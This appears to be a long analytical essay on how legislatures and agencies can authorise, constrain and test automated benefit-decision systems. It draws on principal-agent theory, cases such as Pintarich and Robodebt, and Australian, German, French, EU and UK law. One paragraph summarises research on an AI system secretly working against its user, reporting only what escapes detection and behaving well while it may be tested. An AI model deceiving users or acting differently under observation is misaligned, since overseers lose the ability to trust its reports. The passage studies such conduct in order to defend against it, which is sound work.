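Even an official with enough time may accept a proposal they could improve. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people as working through a case themselves only if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by what is at stake for them, exceeds the effort. For example, an official who would be right in 95% of cases, when the system is right in 90%, does the work only if being right is worth to them more than twenty times the effort. Officials will work for smaller gains in accuracy if the stakes are higher or the effort is lower, but in the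 model they still pass up some improvements unless the effort is zero.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over formal authority, which is that subordinates have more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule them. Software processes a file the same way whether or not someone can reverse the result, so an agency gains nothing by giving up its right to overrule it. But the argument does apply to the officials who work beside the software. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that an organisation that needs people to keep investigating is more likely to leave the decision with them, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. For the housing office, this suggests giving officials the final decision in some categories of case, such as disputed household composition, rather than asking them to approve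 everything.

### What the agency measures and pays for

A limit on decisions controls only what the system may do. The agency also influences how well people build, run and supervise the system, mostly through what the agency measures and rewards.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why strong rewards often go wrong, using the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a delegate divides attention among several tasks, and a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If an important task is impossible to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no rewards, even for tasks that the principal can measure perfectly.

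Rewards can also produce work of no value. Holmström describes a case in which the measured result combines two kinds of work, but only one benefits the party paying for it. Paying more for the result then produces more of both. After American schools began using tests to reward performance, investigators found cheating in 2009 at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

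Automated benefits carry the same risk, because some errors are much easier to measure than others. A household that receives too much appears in a later income check, while a household wrongly refused may never come back. If the invented office paid its supplier for every wrongful grant avoided, the supplier could collect a bonus for cutting wrongful grants from 8,000 to 1,000, despite the 1,000 extra wrongful refusals. It could increase the bonus by making the system stricter.

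Holmström and Milgrom suggest two remedies. An agency can restrict what the delegate may do, since restrictions can replace rewards where performance is hard to measure. The office's ban on automatic refusals is one such restriction. An agency can also split the work, giving one party the tasks that can be measured well and another party the rest. For example, a supplier could earn bonuses for speed and reliability while officials on fixed salaries set the thresholds for refusal.

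Measures that filter out luck are also useful. Holmström shows that extra information improves a contract only if it reveals something about the delegate's conduct that existing measures do not. For example, the system's error rate may rise because more self-employed people, whose cases are harder, applied that year. If staff independently decide a random sample of that year's applications, comparing their results with the system's shows how much of the rise comes from harder cases.

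### Control through procedure

Legislatures can rarely offer an agency a bonus, and they have little time to check its decisions, whether by searching for trouble ("police patrols" in political science) or by waiting for complaints ("fire alarms"). But they can prescribe how the agency must decide. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed in 1987 that many rules of administrative procedure exist to help "elected politicians retain control of policymaking" (quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*). When an agency must give notice, hear comments and publish evidence, politicians learn early what it plans, and the groups they care about can defend themselves.

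Mathew McCubbins thinks the burden of proof is perhaps the most powerful of these procedures. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Fewer new drugs reached the market each year than in other countries. A 1976 law instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that new chemicals were hazardous. The agency had been unable to regulate any of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority, except those that posed an imminent risk.

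Software also needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof, because it has to act even when evidence is missing. Kela's rule refusing applicants who have sent no bank statements puts the burden on the applicant. A rule that continues payments until the agency has confirmed a change of income puts it on the agency. A legislature that leaves this choice to programmers gives up one of its strongest means of control.

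The evidence that procedures keep agencies loyal is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how an American health agency handled comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help, so in this case the duty to consult helped the policy's organised opponents.

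*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies administrative law to AI systems that help govern other AI, for example by setting the level of capability at which a company must run extensive safety tests. Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose, and Caputo thinks the same methods of supervision could work for AI.

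The legislature would first give the system an intelligible principle, as Congress must give an agency, and keep decisions of major importance for itself. The system would then have to give reasons for its decisions. Courts often cannot judge whether an expert agency reached the right answer, but they can check that it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not plausible ones invented later. Caputo also wants public participation, partly because the people affected know things that the decision-maker does not.

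The legislature could give the housing office an intelligible principle by stating how many wrongful grants it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. Only the legislature would be able to change the eligibility rules. Tenants' organisations could comment on the system's rules before launch, and a court could ask for the evidence behind the refusal threshold. Courts should also review the interpretation of the law built into the software. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer, and a programmer's interpretation deserves no more deference than an agency's.

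Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits some problems of AI badly. It fits worst where it relies on officials expecting consequences.

### Where software differs from a human delegate

An official who expects a judge to read the file has a reason to prepare it carefully. Colin McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, objects in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* that software has no career, salary or reputation to protect. He argues that hearings and sanctions depend on people's intentions, which an algorithm doesn't have. Putting pressure on the engineers who built a complex model is an incomplete solution, because they often cannot explain its result.

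His remedy is to control the software around the algorithm, which determines what data can reach it, where it runs and how a new version goes into use. If agencies standardised this infrastructure, they could build policy limits into it and would need fewer specialists to monitor each system. For example, the program that sends out letters could enforce the ban on automatic refusals by blocking any refusal that lacked an official's recorded approval. A limit built into the software does not depend on anyone's incentives, although someone still has to check that officials review each refusal before approving it.

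Penalties and rewards remain useful for influencing the people involved. A minister can decline to renew a supplier's contract, and a manager who launched an untested system can lose their post. Both can know whether anyone compared the system with staff decisions before launch without understanding every calculation. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins concluded that delegation can succeed if the principal can tell good actions from bad ones, or if the delegate has an incentive to consider the principal's welfare. Software cannot meet the second condition by itself, so the agency's ability to recognise errors matters much more.

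The delegation model also assumes that the principal knows the delegate's bias. With a person, the principal can make a rough guess from past decisions, professional background or political views. A learned model may have a bias that its makers did not intend and do not know about. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that one cap for every type of delegate is still the best rule if the principal's losses rise steeply enough with the size of an error. However, the principal must at least know the direction of the bias. An agency that does not know whether its system will be too strict or too generous needs limits on both sides until it has tested enough cases to find out.

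*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a harder case, in which an AI system may be working against the person relying on it and reports only what will escape detection. The paper proposes limiting the system's information and discretion so that even a hostile system can do only bounded damage. It also describes a 2024 study in which testing was enough, provided that the AI had imperfect memory and the person could run many tests. Under those conditions, a misaligned system eventually makes a detectable mistake or behaves well to avoid being caught.

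A system that behaves well because it might be under test is in effect responding to an incentive, which complicates the claim that software never does. Most benefit systems are much simpler. A model with fixed weights gives a file the same score whether or not anyone is testing it, so a fair sample of cases will reveal its bias. An agency cannot rely on such testing for a more capable AI agent, so it has a stronger reason to set hard limits from the start.

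### Delegates who are meant to be independent

Limits, procedures and incentives help keep a delegate close to the principal's wishes, but some delegations are meant to keep the delegate independent. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished ordinary agents from fiduciaries, or trustees. A government appoints a trustee to make its own promises believable, which works only if the government cannot easily interfere.

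Central banks are the usual example. A government may promise low inflation and later be tempted to stimulate the economy, perhaps before an election. Businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boost to the economy. A central banker who shared the government's priorities would give in to the same temptation. As Ball and Gao note, the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that appointing one who cares more about stable prices than the government does can reduce the problem. Gersen and Vermeule use the term "enemy principle" for the general idea that principals sometimes do best to choose delegates who do not share their preferences.

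A trustee's independence has to belong to people with a published mandate and protected posts, rather than to software. Nobody can threaten software or offer it a better job, but whoever controls its settings can change its decisions in a few hours, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. A central banker can refuse a minister's request in public, explain the refusal to parliament and resign.

A housing-benefit office needs little independence of this kind. If the legislature raises the income limit, it wants the office to apply the new limit as soon as the law takes effect, and a system beyond the government's control would defeat that purpose. The weight given to wrongful refusals is a possible exception, because a minister short of money could quietly reduce it at claimants' expense. The legislature could prevent this by setting the weight itself and giving control of the refusal threshold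 to an independent board rather than the ministry or the supplier.

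## Giving the system a legal basis and a responsible official

An agency needs the legal power to let a system make decisions before it can limit those decisions. Benefit statutes usually give the power to decide to a minister or the head of an agency, because legislators assumed a person would read each file. Countries have fitted software into these statutes in different ways, which affects what an agency may automate and whom a household can hold responsible if it is refused benefits.

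### Why an official's power does not pass to software

Legislatures give decision-making powers to legal persons, meaning human beings or entities, such as public corporations, that can bear legal duties. Miller, the ombudsman of New South Wales, explains in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’* (2023) that a minister cannot delegate a statutory power to software as she could to a deputy, because software is not a legal person.

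Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case, officials may make decisions in a minister's name because no minister could personally make every decision that the law assigns to them. Miller thinks the same reasoning could cover some uses of software. But that reasoning depends on necessity, so an agency cannot rely on it merely because a program is cheaper or faster than its staff.

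Discretion is another obstacle to automation. When a legislature gives an official discretion, the official may not replace it with a rigid rule of their own and must stay open to exceptional cases. A program that applies fixed criteria to every file does not allow for such cases. Miller concludes that the system's outputs are unlawful if automation means that nobody exercises the discretion in practice.

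In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the resulting letter before it went out. Pintarich paid, and the office later demanded more interest.

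The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had never decided to waive the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a formal letter by giving evidence about what its official had been thinking, and he pointed out that automated systems were making the assumption that a person reasons before each decision outdated.

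If a program decides alone, nobody forms a conclusion, so under the majority's test there might be no legal decision for a refused household to appeal or an approved one to rely on. But the ruling concerned a single template letter, and later courts need not extend it to decisions made entirely by a program.

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a missing legal basis affects correct decisions too. In the invented housing-benefit office, the system makes 200,000 decisions a year and gets 10,000 wrong. If no law authorised the system, a successful challenge could put all 200,000 in doubt, including the 190,000 that were right.

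### Treating the output as an official's decision

Australia's usual solution is a deeming clause, which treats a program's output as the decision of a particular office-holder. For example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions under her control, and treats those decisions as hers. A household then has a decision to appeal, and no court needs to ask what anybody was thinking. By 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 such provisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). Parliament added them one at a time, many without any safeguards.

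The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare bills, requires express authority whenever a system makes a decision under legislation. The authorising clause must define which decisions it covers and nominate a natural person, by position, who bears ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency. The guidance also allows the agency itself to be nominated if it is a separate legal entity, which somewhat weakens the purpose of naming a person.

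At the invented office, the director would be deemed to make 800 decisions, 40 of them wrong, on each of 250 working days. She could not read them all, but she can answer for whether staff tested the system before launch, whether anyone looks for its errors, and how quickly the office repairs them. A deeming clause also does not settle whether a decision was lawful. Section 6A, for example, was already in the statute when the government used Robodebt to demand money that people did not owe.

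Deeming is harder to defend where the law calls for judgment. In May 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for the support of people with permanent and significant disabilities. Clause 59B(4) would have let the scheme's chief executive use programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgments and form a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly did this. Another clause would have let the minister add further kinds of decision by legislative instrument, without a new act.

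The health minister, Mark Butler, argued that automating "basic administrative functions" would free public servants to spend more time with people, as Campaspe News' *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms* reported. That is a good reason to automate basic functions, but it does not explain why the clause had to cover discretionary decisions. Brennan and colleagues proposed leaving discretion to people except where a program's use of it clearly benefits the person affected. The invented office's rule that the system may grant applications but not refuse them would fit this exception.

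The government agreed to amend the bill in July, partly to strengthen safeguards for participants, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Parliament passed it in August. The provisions on automated administrative action were among the first to take effect, seven days after the law was signed, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026).

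### Limits on discretion in Germany and on learning in France

Germany has a general rule instead of dozens of separate clauses. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to apply a vague term in a way that courts will respect. Tax and social-security law have their own versions, which allow automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated field of the tax return.

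The rule is clear but has gaps. German courts review most vague terms in full, so a phrase such as "appropriate rent" may leave no margin of assessment but still require judgment. Section 35a also covers only full automation, so it doesn't apply when an official approves every recommendation a program makes.

Suppose that 30,000 of the invented office's applications depend on a hardship waiver that the law leaves to the office's discretion. Germany's Section 35a would require staff to decide these. At the usual error rates, staff would wrongly refuse 1,200 and wrongly grant 1,200, while the system would wrongly refuse 1,350 and wrongly grant 150. Using staff would therefore mean 150 fewer wrongful refusals and 1,050 more wrongful grants. These invented figures are less informative than they would be for an income test, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error when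 the law permits several outcomes.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. It reasoned that the authority would set the rules and criteria in advance and the algorithm would only apply them. As a condition, the Council barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

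This does not rule out every learned model. A model whose weights stay fixed after training does not change while in use, and an authority could examine and approve each new version. The explanation requirement is probably harder to meet. The authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated their case. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works, for example because of a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The law also forbids fully automated decisions on administrative appeals.

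A legislature can apply both the German test, which concerns the decision, and the French test, which concerns the program. Either test alone can allow a system that the other would rule out. An opaque model that calculates a fixed entitlement could satisfy Germany's section 35a, and a transparent program that handles hardship waivers by crude criteria could satisfy much of the French law.

### When a score is the decision

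In Europe, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies usually need the last exception, which is why Husbanken's allowance still required a specific provision after decades of automation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions of this kind.

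A government agency might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from someone else and having an official make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA revealed little and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

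The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the rule would not cover SCHUFA, which did know.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that refuses almost everyone whom a supplier's model marks as a fraud risk. The score would then need its own legal basis, even if an official signs the refusal letter. The court did not say how heavily an official must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. An agency can use its own files to estimate how heavily its officials rely on a score, by counting how often they depart from it and checking whether they have time to examine the evidence behind it.

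### Britain's change from near-ban to permission

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, an organisation must tell people that it uses automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer meaningful human intervention.

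The tighter restriction still applies to decisions that use "special category" data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. If the invented office were British, it would face this restriction wherever an award depends on an applicant's disability. The new articles also don't give a public body any power to decide. For benefits, that power comes from the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the minister's decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) reminds London's councils that equality law and administrative law also continue to apply.

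The technology trade association techUK supported the reform, arguing that most automated decisions carry little risk and citing personalised services, faster logins and initial credit checks. The old Article 22 weakens this argument because it covered only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it did not apply to faster logins.

The legal charity Public Law Project argued against this in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*. It warned that a system can discriminate without special category data, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or wealth. It cited the algorithm that lowered the exam grades of disadvantaged English pupils in 2020, and the Dutch SyRI system, which used data such as water bills to select people for fraud investigations. It also objected that ministers could redefine "meaningful human involvement" and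 "significant decision" by regulation. For example, a minister might decide that suspending someone's benefit during an investigation is not a significant decision.

The exam case is weak evidence for keeping the old rule, because that rule applied in Britain at the time and did not prevent the harm. For public bodies, the stronger objection to the new law is that an agency that already has a broad power to decide may never need to ask parliament for specific authority. The old law gave a government a reason to seek that authority and write safeguards into it.

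Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on draft guidance from March to 29 May 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) explains that, under the draft, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions only if a trained person reviews it while it can still change, considers the relevant data and has the power to alter the outcome. Every case needs this review, so spot checks do not count. The invented office's ten officials had time to examine 12,000 of 60,000 proposed refusals. The other 48,000 would be automated decisions under this test, even if an official signed each one.

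Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO found that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support when no one was meaningfully involved in the decisions.

Guidance of this kind is weaker than a statutory code. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code on AI and automated decisions, and Leiu expected the code later in the year. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused" and asked for legislation. The EU is unlikely to follow Britain. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects the EU's Digital Omnibus reforms to clarify the rules at most, and expects Article 22 to remain a prohibition by default.

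### Two plans for a single Australian framework

Australia's deeming clauses leave each agency with its own rules. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a common framework in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation on the framework in January 2025, but the consultation did not produce a law. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill.

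According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would regulate automated decisions that other laws authorise but would not itself authorise any. An agency would still need a deeming clause, and would also have to follow the bill's common rules. It would have to assess the risks beforehand, tell people when a system had decided their case, and give them a meaningful explanation. The bill would bar the automation of discretionary judgments, with specified exceptions, and require that a person be able to override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit them.

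Chaney based the bill on her policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), where she explains why she made the framework broad. She points out that the government's binding policy on AI does not cover most automated decisions, because most of the software involved follows written rules. Robodebt's software did, and perhaps the aged-care tool whose results assessors could not override does too. Her framework also covers decisions that software "materially influenced", which would close the gap that section 35a leaves for rubber-stamped recommendations.

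A definition this wide also covers a routine medical rebate. Chaney would match the safeguards to the risk, and she accepts that some low-risk uses may not need a right of review. The safeguards would then depend largely on who classifies the risk, since an agency has an interest in rating its own system as low-risk.

The government's plan is less specific. In July 2026 it named a framework for federal agencies' automated decisions as one of its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026). In August ministers promised to legislate but gave no date. After Chaney introduced her bill, the Attorney-General's office said the department was still consulting, and *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (Kyabram Free Press) reported that the government was unlikely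 to support her.

OPAX lists her bill as before parliament with no vote recorded, but the entry is only current to 7 September, the day she introduced it. A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start describing significant decisions that computer programs make with personal information. In January, only four of at least 23 federal agencies that used automated decisions disclosed this on their websites.

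### Writing the authorising clause

A benefit statute needs its own clause even under a general framework, because only that statute can specify which of its decisions a program may make. For the invented office, the clause might read:

1. The director may arrange for a computer program to grant applications under this act and to calculate the amount of each award.
2. The program may not refuse an application, decide whether hardship justifies waiving a condition, or decide a review or appeal.
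3. The director must approve each version of the program before the office uses it.
4. A decision by the program counts as the director's decision, and anyone affected may appeal against it as if an official had made it.
5. The director, or an official whom the director authorises, may replace the program's decision with the correct one. The household must have a chance to respond before a replacement reduces its award.
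6. This section expires after three years unless parliament renews it. The director must report to parliament on the program's errors six months before that date.

The first two subsections define the decisions covered and their limits. Parliament should put both in the act itself, as Brennan and colleagues urge, so that a minister cannot extend them by regulation. The third subsection adopts the French requirement of control and also covers rule-based software, because an ordinary update to that software can change thousands of awards.

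The fourth subsection deals with the problem in *Pintarich* and makes the holder of an office responsible, so responsibility passes to the next director when one leaves. That responsibility belongs with someone who controls the budget for testing and can suspend the system, because a junior official without those powers could be blamed for failures but could not prevent them.

Without the fifth subsection, a wrong output might stand until an appeal, because an agency cannot always reopen its own decision. The power it gives has to let a person decide the case afresh. Chaney describes arrangements in aged care and the NDIS under which a reviewer can only reassess the applicant and re-enter the information into the same tool. Drafters also need to settle whether a household can appeal against the director's replacement decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to consider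 this question. The fourth subsection covers only the program's decisions, so the act's ordinary appeal rights would have to extend to the director's decisions.

An expiry date forces parliament to reconsider the system, whereas a required review can produce a report that nobody reads. But if the authorization lapsed by accident, staff would suddenly have to handle 140,000 grants a year, so the director reports six months before the expiry date. By that date, the hypothetical system would have made 420,000 grants, about 3,000 of them wrongly, and parliament could compare that record with a sample of cases that staff had decided independently.

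## Turning the law into rules the system can apply, and testing them

A statute rarely settles every detail needed to write a program that applies it. A housing act may set a limit on "household income" without specifying which register the program should read, which months it should count, or what it should do when a figure is missing. The people who build the software decide these details. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that they are making rules, although they seldom intend to and lack the authority to do so.

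### How programmers make policy

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Citron worried that programmers can change a rule afterwards, where neither the public nor the courts can see the change. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, the one that ended some cancer patients' Medicaid cover. Other rules denied Medicaid to pregnant women and gave food stamps to students who did not qualify. The state took about two years to correct the cancer rule, even though newspapers had reported it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

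Programmers find yes-or-no questions easiest to code, but benefit law is full of exceptions. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Leaving an option off a form can also have the same effect as refusing an applicant. In 2005, Florida's online application was the only way to apply, and it had no option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf, so these relatives could not apply even though state law allowed them to.

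Choosing a threshold is also a policy decision. When a model estimates the risk of an error in an application, someone has to decide how high that risk must be before the agency investigates. The article *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* treats the choice of an acceptable error rate as a value judgment, and calls for authorities to make their analysis of errors transparent and understandable.

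Citron wanted suppliers to publish their source code, with exceptions for systems such as the No-Fly List. She also wanted agencies to test their software against cases written by independent policy experts, and to set up boards where the people affected could comment on the design. She suggested that agencies might not automate internal guidance that had never gone through public rule-making.

She conceded that all coding involves some interpretation and that no agency could consult the public about every instance. But she distinguished permissible readings of the law from new rules. Colorado's system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and she thought this was arguably a new rule that should have gone through public consultation. Publishing the code also helps only if someone competent reads it, and few claimants can. A plain-language list of the interpretive choices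 would reach more people.

### Tracing each rule to its provision

The invented housing-benefit office could keep this list as a register, with one line for each rule in the program. Three lines might look like this:

| Provision | What the program does | Choice the provision leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Income in the month of application" | Reads the tax agency's figure for that month | What to do if the figure is late |
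| "Members of the household" | Counts everyone registered at the address | Whether a lodger counts |
| "Appropriate rent" | Compares the rent with a limit for the district | How high to set the limit |

A lawyer signs each line to confirm that the provision permits this reading. A caseworker signs it too, because caseworkers know from handling files that, for example, people often stay registered at an address for months after moving out. If the lawyer cannot find a provision that supports a rule, the office has to drop the rule or ask the legislature for a new provision. Both sign again whenever a line changes.

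The office should publish the register along with its thresholds, and state how many wrongful refusals and wrongful grants it expects at each threshold and at the nearest alternatives. It could reasonably withhold a threshold for fraud checks, since publishing it could help people avoid the checks, but an outside body should still see it. Tenants' organisations will find twenty worked cases more useful than the code. The office can ask them which results look wrong before it has paid for the finished program.

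### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering overpaid welfare, relied on a rule that would not have received the first signature. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the scheme worked. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had employers' reports of each person's pay, often for a whole year. If a report did not match what the person had declared, the system prompted the person to explain the difference. If there was no satisfactory explanation, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

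Many people on benefits have irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

A hypothetical person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. The person declares everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging spreads the income across all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200, the system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 for each fortnight on benefit. The false debt is 13 × $400 = $5,200, and Robodebt's 10% penalty would raise it to $5,720.

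The size of the false debt depends on the pattern of work. Someone who worked six fortnights at the same wage would get a false debt of about $2,600, while someone who worked only two would get none, because the average would be below $200. A tester who tried only the two-fortnight case, or only the case of a person with the same wage all year, would have found no fault.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which devised the scheme, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal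 or external stakeholders". In February 2015, her department told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed. The draft left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and, where necessary, obtained details from employers before raising a debt. The new scheme was to involve 866,857 reviews, and recipients had to disprove the debt using records up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To push people online, officials left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. In a submission about the scheme, Allens Hub (2023) argued that the decision-maker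 should bear the burden of proof.

Only about 40% of the people contacted in the 2015 pilots responded, which was a clear warning. At that rate, about 520,000 of the planned reviews would be decided without hearing from the person. The department never properly evaluated the pilots, and in September 2016 it went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

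The scheme nevertheless continued for almost three years. The Department of Social Services obtained a second, favourable legal opinion, and in April 2017 the ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules matched the legislation. When tribunal members set aside debts calculated by averaging, the Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging in others. In August 2018 a law firm wrote in draft advice that the practice was impermissible, but the advice was never finalised. Two Federal Court cases led the government to ask the Solicitor-General for advice, and he replied in September 2019 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying solely on averages that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The minister Bill Shorten quoted the commission's estimate that the scheme had cost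 the government A$971 million.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during the preparation of the cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Robodebt's averaging worked as its designers intended, unlike the Colorado system, whose programmers misread rules. Testing the software against its specification would therefore not have found the fault in Robodebt's central rule. Only comparing the rule with the statute could have. A signed register would not have stopped officials who were willing to mislead, but one of them would have had to cite a legal provision that did not exist.

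The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Besides the common legal framework for automation, it asked for a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that departments let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. On design, it recommended that technical specifications show how a compliance program will exclude any group it isn't meant to cover, that agencies consult frontline staff and advocacy bodies, and that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether the plan needs new legislation.

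The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. By 2026 it had carried out those on the budget process, which might have exposed the missing legislation, but the common framework is still not law.

### Testing before the launch

The first tests should use invented cases with known answers, such as the worker with 13 fortnights of earnings. Citron wanted agencies to run these tests before launch, during rollout and after every policy change. In a 2007 audit in Texas, the state's new system got four of six food-stamp cases wrong. The agency should withhold some of its test cases from the supplier, who could otherwise build the program to pass them.

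The system can then decide old cases again for comparison, but some of the officials' original decisions were wrong. Staff at the invented office get 8% of their decisions wrong, so even a perfect system would reach a different answer in about 160 of 2,000 old files. A panel has to settle the files where the answers differ, without knowing which answer came from the software. It should also read some files where the answers match, because both may be wrong.

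Old files are complete, so they do not show how the system copes when register data arrives late or an applicant sends the wrong document. To find out, the office can run the system alongside its staff on new applications. Both decide every case, but only the staff's decision counts, and the staff do not see the system's answer.

In a limited pilot, the system's output affects real households for the first time. Colorado ran its pilot for 20 days in a few counties before it introduced the system across the state. The office should decide before the pilot which result would make it stop, because by the end its managers will have spent money and promised savings.

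Suppose the office's pilot covers 5,000 applications. The system proposes to refuse 1,500, and staff examine each of these before any letter goes out. At 80 minutes a file, this takes 2,000 hours, or about three months' work for five officials. If the system performs as expected, 225 of the proposed refusals will be wrong (4.5% of all applications), with a standard deviation of about 15. The office could agree to stop if the number exceeds 260. It would then stop a system that performs as expected in about 1 pilot in 100, and one that wrongly proposes to refuse 6% of all applications in about 99 pilots in 100. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes errors are independent.

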